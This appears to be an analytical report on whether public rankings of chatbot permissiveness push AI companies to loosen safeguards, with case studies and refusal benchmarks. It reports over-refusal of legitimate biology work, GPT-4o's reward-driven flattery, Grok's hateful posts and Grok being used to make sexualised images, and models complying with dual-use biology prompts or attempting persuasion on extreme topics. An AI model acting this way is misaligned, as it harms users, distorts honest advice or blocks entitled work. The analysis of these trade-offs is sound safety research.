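On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the aim was to let safety and security measures keep up with development. The company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

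Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the training delay, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). But *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) described growing criticism of Anthropic from the AI safety community, which the company had once counted among its closest allies.

Anthropic had faced the same choice in June, when its filters were not yet precise enough for a new model. It released Fable 5 anyway, with a very wide safety margin that blocked legitimate requests from biologists and security workers. In November it delayed the release for everyone instead. The first approach gives most users a better model sooner, but it also draws complaints that a delayed release would not, and each complaint becomes a reason to narrow the margin, possibly before the better filter is ready.

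Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose on the news. One day's price is weak evidence, since investors may have been reacting to something else in an essay of more than 4,000 words, but it counts slightly against the idea that investors will always punish a company for holding back.

Amodei agrees that commercial competition can drive a "race to the bottom", but argues that a "Race to the Top" can counteract it. When Anthropic hires people who chose it for some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is an anecdote, and Amodei has a stake in its being true. This kind of pressure also works best for practices that job candidates can see, and they can't see the precise setting of a biology classifier.

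Besides setting an example, Amodei wants laws that would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security improve to match. One would expect this from a company that is at a disadvantage when it shows restraint and its rivals don't.

### Gemini's pictures of people

Google had a much more public failure in February 2024, when users asked its Gemini chatbot for pictures of historical figures and received racially diverse versions of Nazi-era German soldiers and America's founding fathers. Others complained that Gemini refused to produce pictures of white people. On 22 February Google stopped Gemini from generating any images of people.

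Prabhakar Raghavan, then the Google executive in charge of search, said the next day that Google had tuned the system to show a range of people without allowing for requests where a range made no sense. He said the model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts because it wrongly treated them as sensitive.

Part of the complaint was therefore about over-refusal, and Google's first response was to refuse all requests for images of people. This was a sensible way to prevent further embarrassment while engineers looked for the cause, but it left users who wanted a picture of a Viking worse off. Google began restoring the feature six months later, in late August 2024, with a newer image model and a ban on photorealistic pictures of identifiable people.

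The political effects outlasted the pause. The order on "woke AI" that Trump signed in July 2025 still cited altered images of the Pope and the founding fathers.

### GPT-4o's flattering update

OpenAI's case involved a score that was not public. On 25 April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it praised almost anything they wrote. It also endorsed bad plans and encouraged people's anger. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

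In its account of the failure, OpenAI said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them. The company believed the new reward and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Some expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the standard tests looked good and trial users seemed to like it.

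This is close to what Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts. OpenAI rewarded something easy to measure, and a quality it measured poorly got worse. The company acknowledged that flattery can be dangerous for people in a mental health crisis or considering something risky. The case makes it more plausible that optimising for approval can damage safety without anyone intending it.

This case is weaker evidence about permissiveness rankings. The ratings were private, they covered every kind of conversation, and the damage was flattery, not help with weapons or cyberattacks. Users also noticed the problem at once, because it appeared in their own chats. Most people would never notice that a model had become more willing to answer questions about toxins.

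### Grok's two reversals

On 8 July 2025, Grok's account on X posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The incident started the meme that Grok 4 later found when people asked for its surname. xAI deleted posts, briefly stopped the account from replying in text, and removed the instructions it blamed, including one not to worry about offending people who were politically correct. xAI said the faulty update was active for 16 hours.

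An instruction meant to make Grok more frank about contested subjects contributed to hateful posts that xAI did not want. The company tightened the instructions within days, but it later loosened a prompt after Grok 4 Fast scored poorly on SpeechMap.

The second episode did more direct harm. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, people on X used Grok to edit photographs of real women, and some of children, into sexualised images. On 9 January xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. Critics pointed out that this left the abuse available for a fee. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation. By 15 January xAI had announced that it would stop all users on X, including subscribers, from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

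xAI had the most permissive reputation of any large AI company, and that did not protect it. The victims were identifiable, the images were public, and regulators already had laws that applied. Hazardous requests about weapons or cyberattacks usually lack all of these features, because the answer goes to one person in a private conversation.

### Which way public anger pushed

| Case | Main pressure | Direction | What changed |
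|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini images, February 2024 | Public anger over absurd images and refusals | Tighter for six months | Scope |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Users' complaints about flattery | Neither | Training, by restoring the earlier version |
| Grok, July 2025 | Public anger over hateful posts | Tighter | Instructions |
| Grok images, January 2026 | Public anger and regulators | Tighter | Scope |
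| Fable 5's hidden limit, June 2026 | Researchers' anger | Neither | Visibility |
| Fable 5's return, July 2026 | Export controls | Tighter | Threshold for one kind of request |
| Fable 5 biology, August 2026 | Planned, with complaints from users | Looser | Discrimination and threshold |
| Fable 5.1 cybersecurity, September 2026 | Planned, with complaints from customers | Looser | Scope and discrimination |
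| New Anthropic models, November 2026 | Criticism from the safety community | Tighter | Release withheld |

In these cases, companies tightened three safeguards and made one visible in response to bursts of public anger, but loosened none. Anthropic loosened two safeguards after steadier complaints from customers, and had promised both changes in advance. Google, OpenAI and xAI made their first changes within days of the outcry, while Anthropic took 59 days to narrow its biology filter and 84 to release the new cyber filter.

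Some of that difference is technical. A company can switch off a feature in an afternoon, but it needs weeks to build a filter that blocks less without letting more harmful content through. Anthropic's slow pace is therefore mildly encouraging, because the company could have raised its thresholds in June if it had only wanted to placate customers.

However, this list consists of famous cases and is not a representative sample. It omits Claude 3, which refused less after customers complained about Claude 2.1, and Grok 4 Fast, which refused less after a poor score. Including them would double the number of cases in which safeguards were loosened. Anthropic accounts for five of the nine rows, partly because it publishes so much about its filters, and its practices may not be typical.

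The list also overrepresents changes that tightened safeguards. A shocking image spreads online within hours, so people hear about the safeguard that failed and the company's hurried repair. A company that quietly raises its threshold for blocking requests attracts no such attention. If such a change led a model to answer more hazardous requests, the people who benefited would have every reason not to report it.

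## Whether loosening reaches hazardous requests

Outsiders who want to measure spillover have to send hazardous requests themselves. *RefusalBench* did this for biology in May 2026. It gave 19 models the same protein-design tasks at three levels of risk, and separately checked whether each model would refuse requests that no model should answer.

The main test has 47 sets of three prompts. Within a set, the task stays the same and only the target protein changes. One set asks for a new protein that binds tightly to a target. The target is an ordinary human protein in the harmless version, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium in the borderline version, and a bacterial toxin on the US list of dangerous biological agents in the dual-use version. A model that refuses only the dual-use version is probably reacting to the target rather than the type of task.

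Each model received each prompt five times, with a short system prompt telling it to be a helpful research assistant and answer as completely as possible. Three AI judges graded the answers. No judge came from a company whose models it graded, and the researchers used different judges for a model they added later. All three judges disagreed on only 2% of answers, nearly always about the kind of refusal.

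The should-refuse set adds 15 prompts that involve the same dangerous proteins and organisms but ask for practical steps toward a harmful goal, with no mention of medicine or defence. A simple program scored the answers by looking for refusal phrases near the beginning and counted blocked or empty answers as refusals. Its labels matched the AI judges' labels on 97% of 150 answers from the main test, and its only mistakes were missed refusals.

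### Permissive on speech, divided on biology

SpeechMap has scores for several of the same models:

| Model | SpeechMap requests completed | Harmless biology refused | Dual-use biology refused | Should-refuse trials refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 98.2% with reasoning, 62.6% without | 3.0% | 81.7% | 75 of 75 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 98.1% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1 of 75 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.7% | 32.9% | 100% | 75 of 75 |
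| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.8% with reasoning, 29.0% without | 32.3% | 100% | 75 of 75 |

xAI and Mistral have both led SpeechMap's company ranking, but their models did the opposite of each other when a request was openly dangerous. A model can therefore write almost any political essay and still refuse to help with a biological weapon.

The comparison depends partly on whether Grok reasoned before answering, which *RefusalBench* does not state. With reasoning on, Grok matched Mistral's models on SpeechMap, completing about 98% of requests. If *RefusalBench* tested Grok with reasoning off, the contrast in biology is less surprising, because in that mode Grok was much less permissive on speech than Mistral. Even then, it completed more than twice as many SpeechMap requests as Claude Sonnet 4.6.

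It is also unclear whether Grok itself refused or a filter blocked the request. All Claude refusals in the should-refuse set came from a filter. If Grok's did too, xAI's permissive training on speech may not have affected the part of the system that handles dangerous biology.

Mistral's result is alarming, and the crude scoring program doesn't explain it. The AI judges graded the dual-use prompts separately and found that Mistral Large 3 fully complied with 81.3% of them. Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3.2 also refused only one should-refuse trial each. But Mistral's models were permissive before SpeechMap existed, so the ranking probably didn't cause this. The researchers also didn't grade how much the answers would have helped an attacker.

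Models from the same company differed greatly too. GPT-5.5 refused all 75 should-refuse trials, while the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini refused eight. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 72, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite refused 34. A single company-wide score, like the SpeechMap Index, would hide such gaps even if it included hazardous prompts.

Grok's perfect score on this set is less conclusive than a perfect score on 75 different prompts would be. The 75 trials are 15 prompts run five times each, and a model tends to treat the same prompt the same way each time. If we count only the 15 prompts, the result is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 18%.

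The prompts are also openly harmful, whereas an attacker would probably disguise the request. *Biosecurity*, a page from Latch, a company that builds AI agents for biology, lists a benchmark with 46 tasks that hide a hazard inside a realistic research scenario and 61 legitimate tasks. Across 16 combinations of a model and the software running it, refusal rates ranged from 1% to 62% on the hazardous tasks and from 7% to 74% on the legitimate ones. Many combinations refused the legitimate tasks about as often as the hazardous ones, or more often. Most refusals came from filters that acted before the model started to reason.

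### Claude Opus 4.7 and the opposite error

One company became much stricter during the period *RefusalBench* covers. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.3% of the harmless prompts, and its successor, Opus 4.7, refused 76.6%. Both refused every dual-use prompt, so Youden's J, the dual-use refusal rate minus the harmless refusal rate, fell from 0.667 to 0.234. The newer model consistently refused 23 prompts that the older one had answered, 21 of them harmless, and no prompts changed in the other direction.

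*RefusalBench* calls this a step backward in calibration with no safety benefit. It is right that the change hurts biologists, but its test could not show a safety benefit because Opus 4.6 already refused 100% of the dual-use prompts. Anthropic may have wanted a wider safety margin against disguised requests and jailbreaks, which *RefusalBench* does not include. The change is still evidence against a general race toward permissiveness, since Anthropic became stricter despite being near the bottom of SpeechMap's ranking.

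Anthropic later reversed part of the increase. In the live *RefusalBench* results, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 57% of the harmless prompts and still refused every dual-use one, though two of the three judges had changed by then.

The researchers have a commercial reason to stress over-refusal. They all work for Applied Scientific Intelligence, which develops benchmarks and models for biology and chemistry, according to the company's Hugging Face page. A company like that loses time whenever a model refuses routine protein work. The researchers published their main prompts and code, which lets others check the results. But they kept the should-refuse prompts private for safety, so outsiders can't judge whether those were fair.

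Their preferred version of J also treats refusing a dual-use prompt as correct, which is debatable because a protein that binds to a toxin could be the start of an antidote. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused only 17% of the dual-use prompts, which gives it a J of 0.132. Replacing those prompts with the should-refuse prompts raises its J to 0.922. Grok 4.20 does well either way, with 0.787 and 0.970.

### Why a correlation across models settles little

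The results of two larger studies seem to conflict on whether models that refuse less are also less safe. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) tested 25 models and found a rank correlation of 0.878 between refusing toxic prompts and refusing harmless ones that look toxic. For example, Claude 3 Opus refused to list common passwords that people should avoid. Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation (−0.032) between over-refusal and unsafe compliance in the 21 open models they tested.

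Part of the disagreement comes from how the researchers defined safety. Cui and colleagues counted a model as safe when it refused a toxic prompt, so a model that tends to refuse everything scores high on both measures. Al Hasan and Biswas counted unsafe answers, so a model could answer a toxic prompt and still count as safe. The studies also tested different models. Cui and colleagues included commercial systems from 2023 and 2024, often several versions from one company, while the later study included many small models from around the world. With only 21 models, the true correlation could also plausibly be anywhere from about −0.46 to 0.41.

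Even a precise correlation of zero would not show that a company can loosen a model safely. Suppose four companies' safeguards follow the earlier bell-curve model with different levels of discrimination, *d*, and all four companies raise their refusal thresholds by half a standard deviation.

| Company | *d* | Harmless requests refused, before and after | Hazardous requests answered, before and after |
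|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 6.7%, then 2.3% | 6.7%, then 15.9% |
| B | 2 | 6.7%, then 2.3% | 30.9%, then 50.0% |
| C | 2 | 30.9%, then 15.9% | 6.7%, then 15.9% |
| D | 1 | 30.9%, then 15.9% | 30.9%, then 50.0% |

The correlation between the two errors across companies is exactly zero both before and after the change, even though every company became more dangerous by refusing less. It is zero because two effects cancel out: differences in discrimination make the two errors rise together, while differences in threshold make one rise as the other falls.

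A strong correlation like the one *OR-Bench* found can't settle the question either. Safer models also tended to refuse more harmless requests, but a company might still have gotten better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and so reduced both unnecessary refusals and harmful answers.

Some of the older evidence compares successive versions of one model, which is a better test. Cui and colleagues found that later versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo refused fewer harmless prompts but also fewer toxic ones, as a higher threshold for refusal would produce. By contrast, Al Hasan and Biswas found that over-refusal stayed low across generations of Qwen models while unsafe compliance on a hate-speech test fell slightly. OpenAI released all the GPT-3.5 versions before SpeechMap launched, so SpeechMap did not cause that loosening.

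### Changing the instructions and nothing else

*RefusalBench* also includes a small experiment that bears more directly on the worry about quick fixes. It tested five models on 36 of the paper's prompts, a third at each risk level, under four setups. One had no system prompt. In the other three, the system prompt told the model to use professional judgement about dual-use risks, vouched for the user as a qualified researcher, or told the model to refuse when in doubt.

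The two Claude models refused every borderline and dual-use prompt in all four setups. Vouching for the user did not reduce refusals, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused more harmless prompts with vouching (61.7%) than in the main test (41.7%). Nearly all of these refusals came from Anthropic's filter. That fits the argument that loosening a chatbot's political answers need not weaken a separate filter.

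The system prompt had more effect on models that rely more on their own judgement. DeepSeek R1 refused 15.0% of the prompts with no system prompt and 4.4% with one that vouched for the user. Amazon Nova Pro refused none in three of the setups and 86.7% when told to refuse when in doubt. A third of the prompts were harmless, so that instruction must have made it refuse at least 60% of those. Mistral Large 3 went from no refusals to 35.6%. A business that uses it can therefore make it stricter, but the published results don't show whether it refused the right prompts.

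This experiment used research tasks rather than the should-refuse prompts, so a looser instruction might have less effect on an openly harmful request. It also didn't test xAI's edit to Grok 4 Fast, the case that matters most for the race argument. Nobody appears to have published a test of that model on hazardous requests before and after the edit.

### Google's correction to Gemini

Google has published figures from before and after it deliberately reduced its models' refusals. According to its technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the Gemini 2.0 models were much safer than the 1.5 models but refused many kinds of harmless request. Google therefore trained the 2.5 models to be more helpful.

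| Measure | 1.5 Flash | 2.0 Flash | 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy violations, English text | Baseline | −12.7% | −8.2% |
| Policy violations, multilingual text | Baseline | −7.8% | +1.1% |
| Helpfulness and following instructions | Baseline | −13.2% | +13.6% |
| Dangerous-content violations found by automated attackers | 38.3% | 25.2% | 26.9% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash was far more helpful than 2.0 Flash, but it lost about a third of the earlier safety improvement in English and all of it in the multilingual test.

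Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) compares the two models. Violations rose by 8.7 percentage points for text and 12.9 points for requests with images, while the score for following instructions safely rose by 33.5 points. In an earlier preview, text violations had risen by 4.1 points and the instruction-following score by 30.1. The final version therefore had about twice the preview's increase in text violations, with a slightly larger gain in following instructions safely.

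These figures are good evidence of spillover, but mostly not onto hazardous requests. Google reviewed the flagged answers by hand and concluded that the great majority were false alarms or not serious. The remaining problems were mostly in responses to explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful content, often in fiction. Google was judging its own product, but a separate internal team, using prompts the developers hadn't seen, also found the new model about as safe as 2.0 Flash.

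The dangerous-content row is closer to the central worry, since that category includes instructions for causing real-world harm. Its violation rate rose by 1.7 points between 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash. *Gemini 2.5* doesn't give the number of attempts, so the rise could be chance, and the rate was still far below that of 1.5 Flash. Over two generations, Google reduced both dangerous content and unhelpful answers, which suggests the models got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

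Even if the violation rate stays the same, each violation can become more dangerous as models improve. Google found that Gemini 2.5 Pro often gave more detailed and accurate answers than its predecessors to the same sensitive questions about biology, radiation and nuclear technology. The model did not reach any of the company's thresholds for severe risk, though it set off an early warning for help with cyberattacks.

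SpeechMap could hardly have prompted this loosening, because Google's preview came out the same month the ranking launched. Google saw the over-refusal in its own tests. The case still shows what a company may give up when it corrects over-refusal.

### Persuasion on extreme topics

SpeechMap rewards models for writing persuasive, one-sided text, so if loosening on contested speech spreads, it should reach persuasive text for extreme causes early. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, tested whether AI models would attempt such persuasion. The researchers had one model try to change a simulated person's mind over several messages, and another model judged whether it had tried to persuade, regardless of whether it succeeded. The topics ranged from matters of taste to conspiracy theories and serious crimes.

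In February 2026, Kowal, Timm and colleagues tested newer models and found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade people of clearly harmful ideas such as terrorism or violence (*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, 2026). In the 2025 tests, even the most cautious model had tried in about a quarter of cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted harmful persuasion 35% of the time, but its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, did so in almost every case.

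Spillover from permissiveness would produce this pattern, since Google had been climbing SpeechMap's ranking while OpenAI and Anthropic started near the bottom. But the details suggest poor control at least as much as deliberate loosening. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was about 90% on a low reasoning setting and about 25% on a high one. Rates for successive Gemini Pro releases had also risen and fallen over the previous year with no clear trend, and the smaller Gemini 3 Flash did better than Gemini 3 Pro.

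GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 achieved their low rates while declining only 15–20% of requests about conspiracy theories or undermining human control of AI. Kowal and colleagues conclude that companies can bring extreme persuasion close to zero if they work at it. Google could presumably do the same while keeping most of its permissiveness on political speech.

Persuading people to support a terrible cause is a serious failure, but it differs from giving technical help with a weapon. The researchers note that leading models refuse almost every direct request for help with a serious crime, even when they would argue in favour of it. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) found no improvement in a newer Gemini release under adversarial testing.

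### Training against over-refusal

Researchers have also tried to reduce over-refusal directly while measuring both refusals of harmless requests and compliance with hazardous ones. Their work shows why these two errors are linked and how a developer might reduce one without increasing the other.

The link between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones appears early in training. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, ordinary safety training raised the share of harmful prompts that two models handled safely to more than 90%, but it also made them refuse over 20% of harmless prompts that looked harmful. Partway through training, a smaller model had about a 10% chance of refusing even ordinary prompts.

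Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, looked for the cause of over-refusal inside the models. A language model processes text in a series of layers. Harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes formed visibly separate groups in the middle layers of Llama-2-7B-Chat, but the groups increasingly overlapped in later layers. The model seems to separate the two kinds of prompt and then partly lose that distinction before it writes an answer.

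Training adds to the problem. Each example produces a gradient, a list of small adjustments that would make the desired answer more or less likely. The gradients from harmful examples were very similar to one another, so they reinforced each other along a few shared directions. To see what this does to a harmless look-alike, Chen and colleagues define its preference for refusing as:

m = log p(refusal) − log p(helpful answer)

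A training step of size η on harmful examples changes this preference by approximately η(A + R), where A is the effect along the shared refusal directions and R is the effect along all other directions. When A is positive and larger than the magnitude of R, the step makes the model more likely to refuse the harmless prompt, even though every training example is labeled correctly.

Their remedy leaves the harmful examples alone and changes how the model learns from the harmless look-alikes. If g is the gradient from a look-alike and P picks out the part of it that lies along the refusal directions, the method trains on:

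g − Pg

The model can still learn to answer the harmless prompt from the rest of the update, but the update no longer moves it along the directions that matter most for refusing harmful prompts. This guards against spillover during training. The method also trains the final layer to separate harmless prompts from harmful ones.

Chen and colleagues report relative improvements over the next-best method of up to 14.03% on over-refusal and up to 1.20% on safety. These are the best cases, so typical gains are smaller. The researchers considered the easier approach of giving harmful examples less weight, but decided against it because it might weaken the refusals that the model needs.

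The choice of harmless training examples also matters. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* compared a general collection of harmless requests with examples built around the innocent phrases that appear in harmful requests. Training a Llama 2 model with the general collection sharply increased its refusals of harmless prompts. Training with the matched examples kept those refusals much lower while still making the model safer, and it required far fewer examples.

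These training experiments mainly used small open models and standard collections of harmful prompts. They don't show how well the methods would protect a leading model from someone who hides a dangerous biology request inside an ordinary research task.

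## What ratings did in other industries

SpeechMap is less than two years old, and nobody has shown whether it changes how AI companies protect against weapons or cyberattacks. Hospitals, restaurants, law schools and bond issuers have faced public ratings for much longer, and researchers have studied what those ratings improved and harmed. Drug regulators also face pressure to approve drugs faster and, like AI safeguards, can err by allowing something harmful or blocking something useful.

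### Surgeons who could turn patients away

In December 1990, New York State began publishing each hospital's death rate after coronary bypass surgery. It added rates for individual surgeons in 1992, the year Pennsylvania began publishing both. The two states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons who examined a patient could notice risks that the data did not include. A surgeon could therefore get a better rating by operating well or by declining patients who seemed likely to die.

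Suppose 20 of a surgeon's patients are sicker than the state's records show. If the surgeon operates on all 20, two die. If the surgeon declines and they get a weaker treatment, four die. Declining keeps two deaths off the surgeon's record but causes two more deaths overall.

Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, found evidence of this kind of selection. They used records of older Americans from 1987 to 1994 to compare changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states, and measured illness by a patient's hospital spending in the previous year. Bypass patients in the two states became roughly 4% to 5% less ill relative to those elsewhere. Heart attack patients, who arrive as emergencies and are hard to turn away, did not become less ill by comparison.

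The sicker heart attack patients did worse. Among those who had been in hospital the year before, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, compared with a typical rate of 9.4%. Repeat heart attacks rose by about 0.5 points, compared with 5.5%. Deaths in this group clearly rose in only one of two versions of the analysis. Healthier patients had more bypass operations but gained little from them.

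Deaths among bypass patients fell by about one percentage point under the report cards, which Dranove and colleagues attribute to surgeons choosing healthier patients. Looking only at bypass patients would therefore make the report cards seem more successful than they were. One benefit was that more of the severely ill patients went to teaching hospitals. The study covers only the first few years, so it can't show whether weaker surgeons later improved or stopped operating.

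Dranove and colleagues suggest rating hospitals on all patients with an illness, not only those who have an operation. Outside tests of AI refusals already do something similar, because the tester chooses the prompts and a company can't remove the ones its model declines. But companies can choose the cases when they publish their own figures, as Meta did with the topics for Llama 4's refusal rate. Ranks also depend on how the tester treats refused questions, which is why Claude Fable 5 had two very different ranks on the same science exam.

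### Restaurants rated on safety itself

In January 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants a card after each hygiene inspection, with an A for 90 points or more, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. By the end of the year, most restaurants were in cities that required them to display the card.

*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) followed 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998, before and after the introduction of hygiene grade cards. Before the cards, a change in a restaurant's hygiene score didn't affect its revenue. Where restaurants had to display them, the cards raised revenue by 5.7% at A-grade restaurants and lowered it by 1% at C-grade ones. Inspection scores rose by 4.4 points on average, and hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by about 20%.

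The fall in admissions became the best-known result, but it has not held up well. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) extended the hospital data from five years to 26. It found that Southern California had the state's largest salmonella outbreak, which peaked around 1994, so illness was already falling when the cards were introduced. The original method also produced the same "effect" in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading.

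In a reply to that paper, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their result but conceded that the decline in Los Angeles was not statistically significant compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the cards might have improved hygiene in other counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, found this implausible because the fall was equally large across the region in the first quarter of 1998, before inspectors could have visited most of the 20,000 restaurants in Los Angeles. They add that the main source of the outbreak appears to have been a single egg ranch, which is a more convincing explanation for the decline.

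Some later evidence from New York City supports grades. Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) reports that Salmonella infections there fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state in the five years after grading began. But this also compares one place with its surroundings, so something other than the grades could explain the drop.

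The findings on scores and revenue still stand, since Ho and colleagues did not re-examine them. However, some of the higher scores came from lenient inspectors. After the cards were introduced, an unusual number of restaurants scored exactly 90, and Jin and Leslie think inspectors were overlooking a violation to give them an A. The Transparency Policy Project describes grade inflation in San Diego as well.

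Restaurant grades rewarded cleanliness, but a company can raise its SpeechMap score by loosening every safeguard it has. Even when a rating includes safety, any reduction in harm may be hard to detect. Ho and colleagues found that sound statistical methods could miss even a large effect of restaurant grading, because a few outbreaks cause most hospital admissions for food poisoning. AI-assisted disasters should be much rarer than outbreaks, so a useful rating of safeguards would have to test how models respond to hazardous requests, without waiting for injuries.

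Leslie cautioned that the restaurant lesson doesn't apply everywhere (Stanford GSB, 2005). Some people want the cheapest health plan and others want the best care, so a single grade for health plans would mean different things to different people. Nearly everyone wants a clean kitchen, but people disagree about whether a chatbot should write one-sided political posts.

### Law schools that distrusted their ranking

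The magazine *U.S. News & World Report* has ranked American law schools every year since 1990. *Fear of Falling* (Sauder and Espeland, 2007) draws on interviews with 140 administrators, teachers and other staff. Most administrators thought the rankings harmed legal education, but they reorganised their schools around the rankings. Schools spent more on marketing to improve their reputation in the magazine's surveys, and more on scholarships for students whose grades and test scores would raise the school's averages.

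Some schools also changed which students counted towards their ranking. *Rankings and Reactivity* (Espeland and Sauder, 2007) describes schools moving applicants with lower test scores into part-time programmes, which the ranking left out at the time. The schools' average test scores rose although they taught the same students.

Administrators went along with a ranking they disliked because applicants used it. A separate statistical analysis found that a school's rank affected how many people applied, how many of them were top students, and how many admitted students enrolled. There is no comparable evidence that SpeechMap scores affect which models customers choose. If they did, an AI company would face pressure to improve its score even if it disliked the ranking.

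Sauder and Espeland also interviewed 30 administrators at business schools, which several publications rank. They reported many of the same problems, but deans said that multiple rankings made small changes in rank matter less and made outsiders more sceptical of the rankings. AI companies are in a similar situation, since SpeechMap and the AI Safety Index rank some of them very differently. Conflicting scores should weaken the pressure to answer more requests, but also the pressure from rankings that reward safety.

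### Credit ratings paid for by borrowers

A credit rating is an agency's judgement of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. The borrower usually pays for the rating, so an agency that is too strict may lose customers. But investors need accurate ratings, so an agency with a bad reputation has trouble selling its own.

Moody's and S&P dominated credit rating until Fitch became a serious competitor. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) used Fitch's growth to test whether more competition improved ratings. As Fitch gained market share, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings. Their ratings also became less closely correlated with the interest rates investors demanded and worse at predicting default. Safer borrowers could explain higher ratings, but they would not explain why the ratings became less informative.

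Other researchers dispute this. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) re-examined the link and accounted for the possibility that Fitch had grown most in industries that already differed from others. After that adjustment, Fitch's market share no longer predicted inflated ratings. The conflict of interest is real, but it is unclear how much competition between agencies worsens it.

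Credit ratings are a closer parallel to safety audits than to permissiveness rankings, because AI companies don't pay SpeechMap for their scores. Under the White House accord, six companies agreed to hire outside auditors. If a company can choose its auditor and replace one that finds too many problems, the auditor has a reason to be lenient.

### Drug approval and the two errors

A drug regulator can err by approving a dangerous drug or by keeping a useful one from patients who need it. The victims of delay are harder to identify than the victims of a dangerous drug, because nobody can say which patients an earlier approval would have saved.

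From the 1970s, critics of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) complained of a "drug lag" because some medicines reached patients in Europe years earlier. AIDS activists protested at the FDA's headquarters in 1988. Under a 1992 law, drug companies began paying fees that let the agency hire more reviewers, and the agency accepted review deadlines.

The FDA's drug-review deadlines tracked delay but not unsafe approvals, much as a permissiveness ranking tracks refusals but not unsafe answers. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that approvals bunched up just before the deadlines. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later being required to carry the FDA's most serious warning.

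These estimates are very uncertain. The 95% interval for withdrawals runs from 1.3 to 27.8, because few drugs are withdrawn. FDA staff also challenged the data. In a 2012 analysis, Carpenter and colleagues again linked approvals just before the deadline to more safety problems. Still, hard cases take longer to review, so some risky drugs might have been approved close to the deadline anyway.

The law may have been worthwhile even if it let some bad drugs through. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that faster access to drugs saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety led to the loss of at most about 56,000. The fees also paid for more reviewers, which could make decisions faster and better. A permissiveness ranking doesn't give companies money to improve their safeguards.

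Needless AI refusals are more visible than unsafe answers. Permissiveness rankings therefore draw attention to the error that users already notice, whereas critics of the FDA had to draw attention to the hidden victims of the agency's caution.

### Which conditions hold for AI refusals

| Rating or target | Did it count the main harm? | How soon did the harm show? | Who paid for it? | Could those rated choose their cases? |
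|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon report cards | Not for patients turned away | Within a year, but only in wider data | State governments | Yes |
| Restaurant grades | Yes, through hygiene | Often within days, but hard to trace | Mostly local government | No |
| Law school rankings | No | Slowly | A magazine | Partly |
| Credit ratings | Yes, the risk of default | Often after years | Borrowers | No, but they could choose the agency |
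| Drug review deadlines | No | Often after years | Government and drug companies | No |
| SpeechMap | No | Perhaps never | Donors | No |

Five cases are too few to show which condition matters most, but the clearest damage came where a score left out a harm and the people being rated could shift the burden onto someone else. SpeechMap also leaves out the main harm, which is harder to see than the harms in the other cases. But companies can't choose its prompts or pay for a better score. It has less power than a government deadline, and there is no evidence that it influences customers the way the law school ranking influenced students.

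The comparison makes AI look safer in one respect. A surgeon who turned away a sick patient caused harm through that decision itself, whereas an AI company can loosen its model's political answers without changing a separate weapons classifier. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, the tasks of answering political questions and blocking weapons requests compete less.

In other respects AI looks more dangerous. Attackers reword requests that a model refuses, whereas salmonella doesn't change in response to a failed inspection. The worst harm from AI could also be much larger than anything a bad restaurant or surgeon could cause. Loosening standards for convenience, even to a degree that would be reasonable in another industry, could therefore be unjustified if it makes help with biological weapons easier to get.

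## How to report helpfulness without rewarding unsafe compliance

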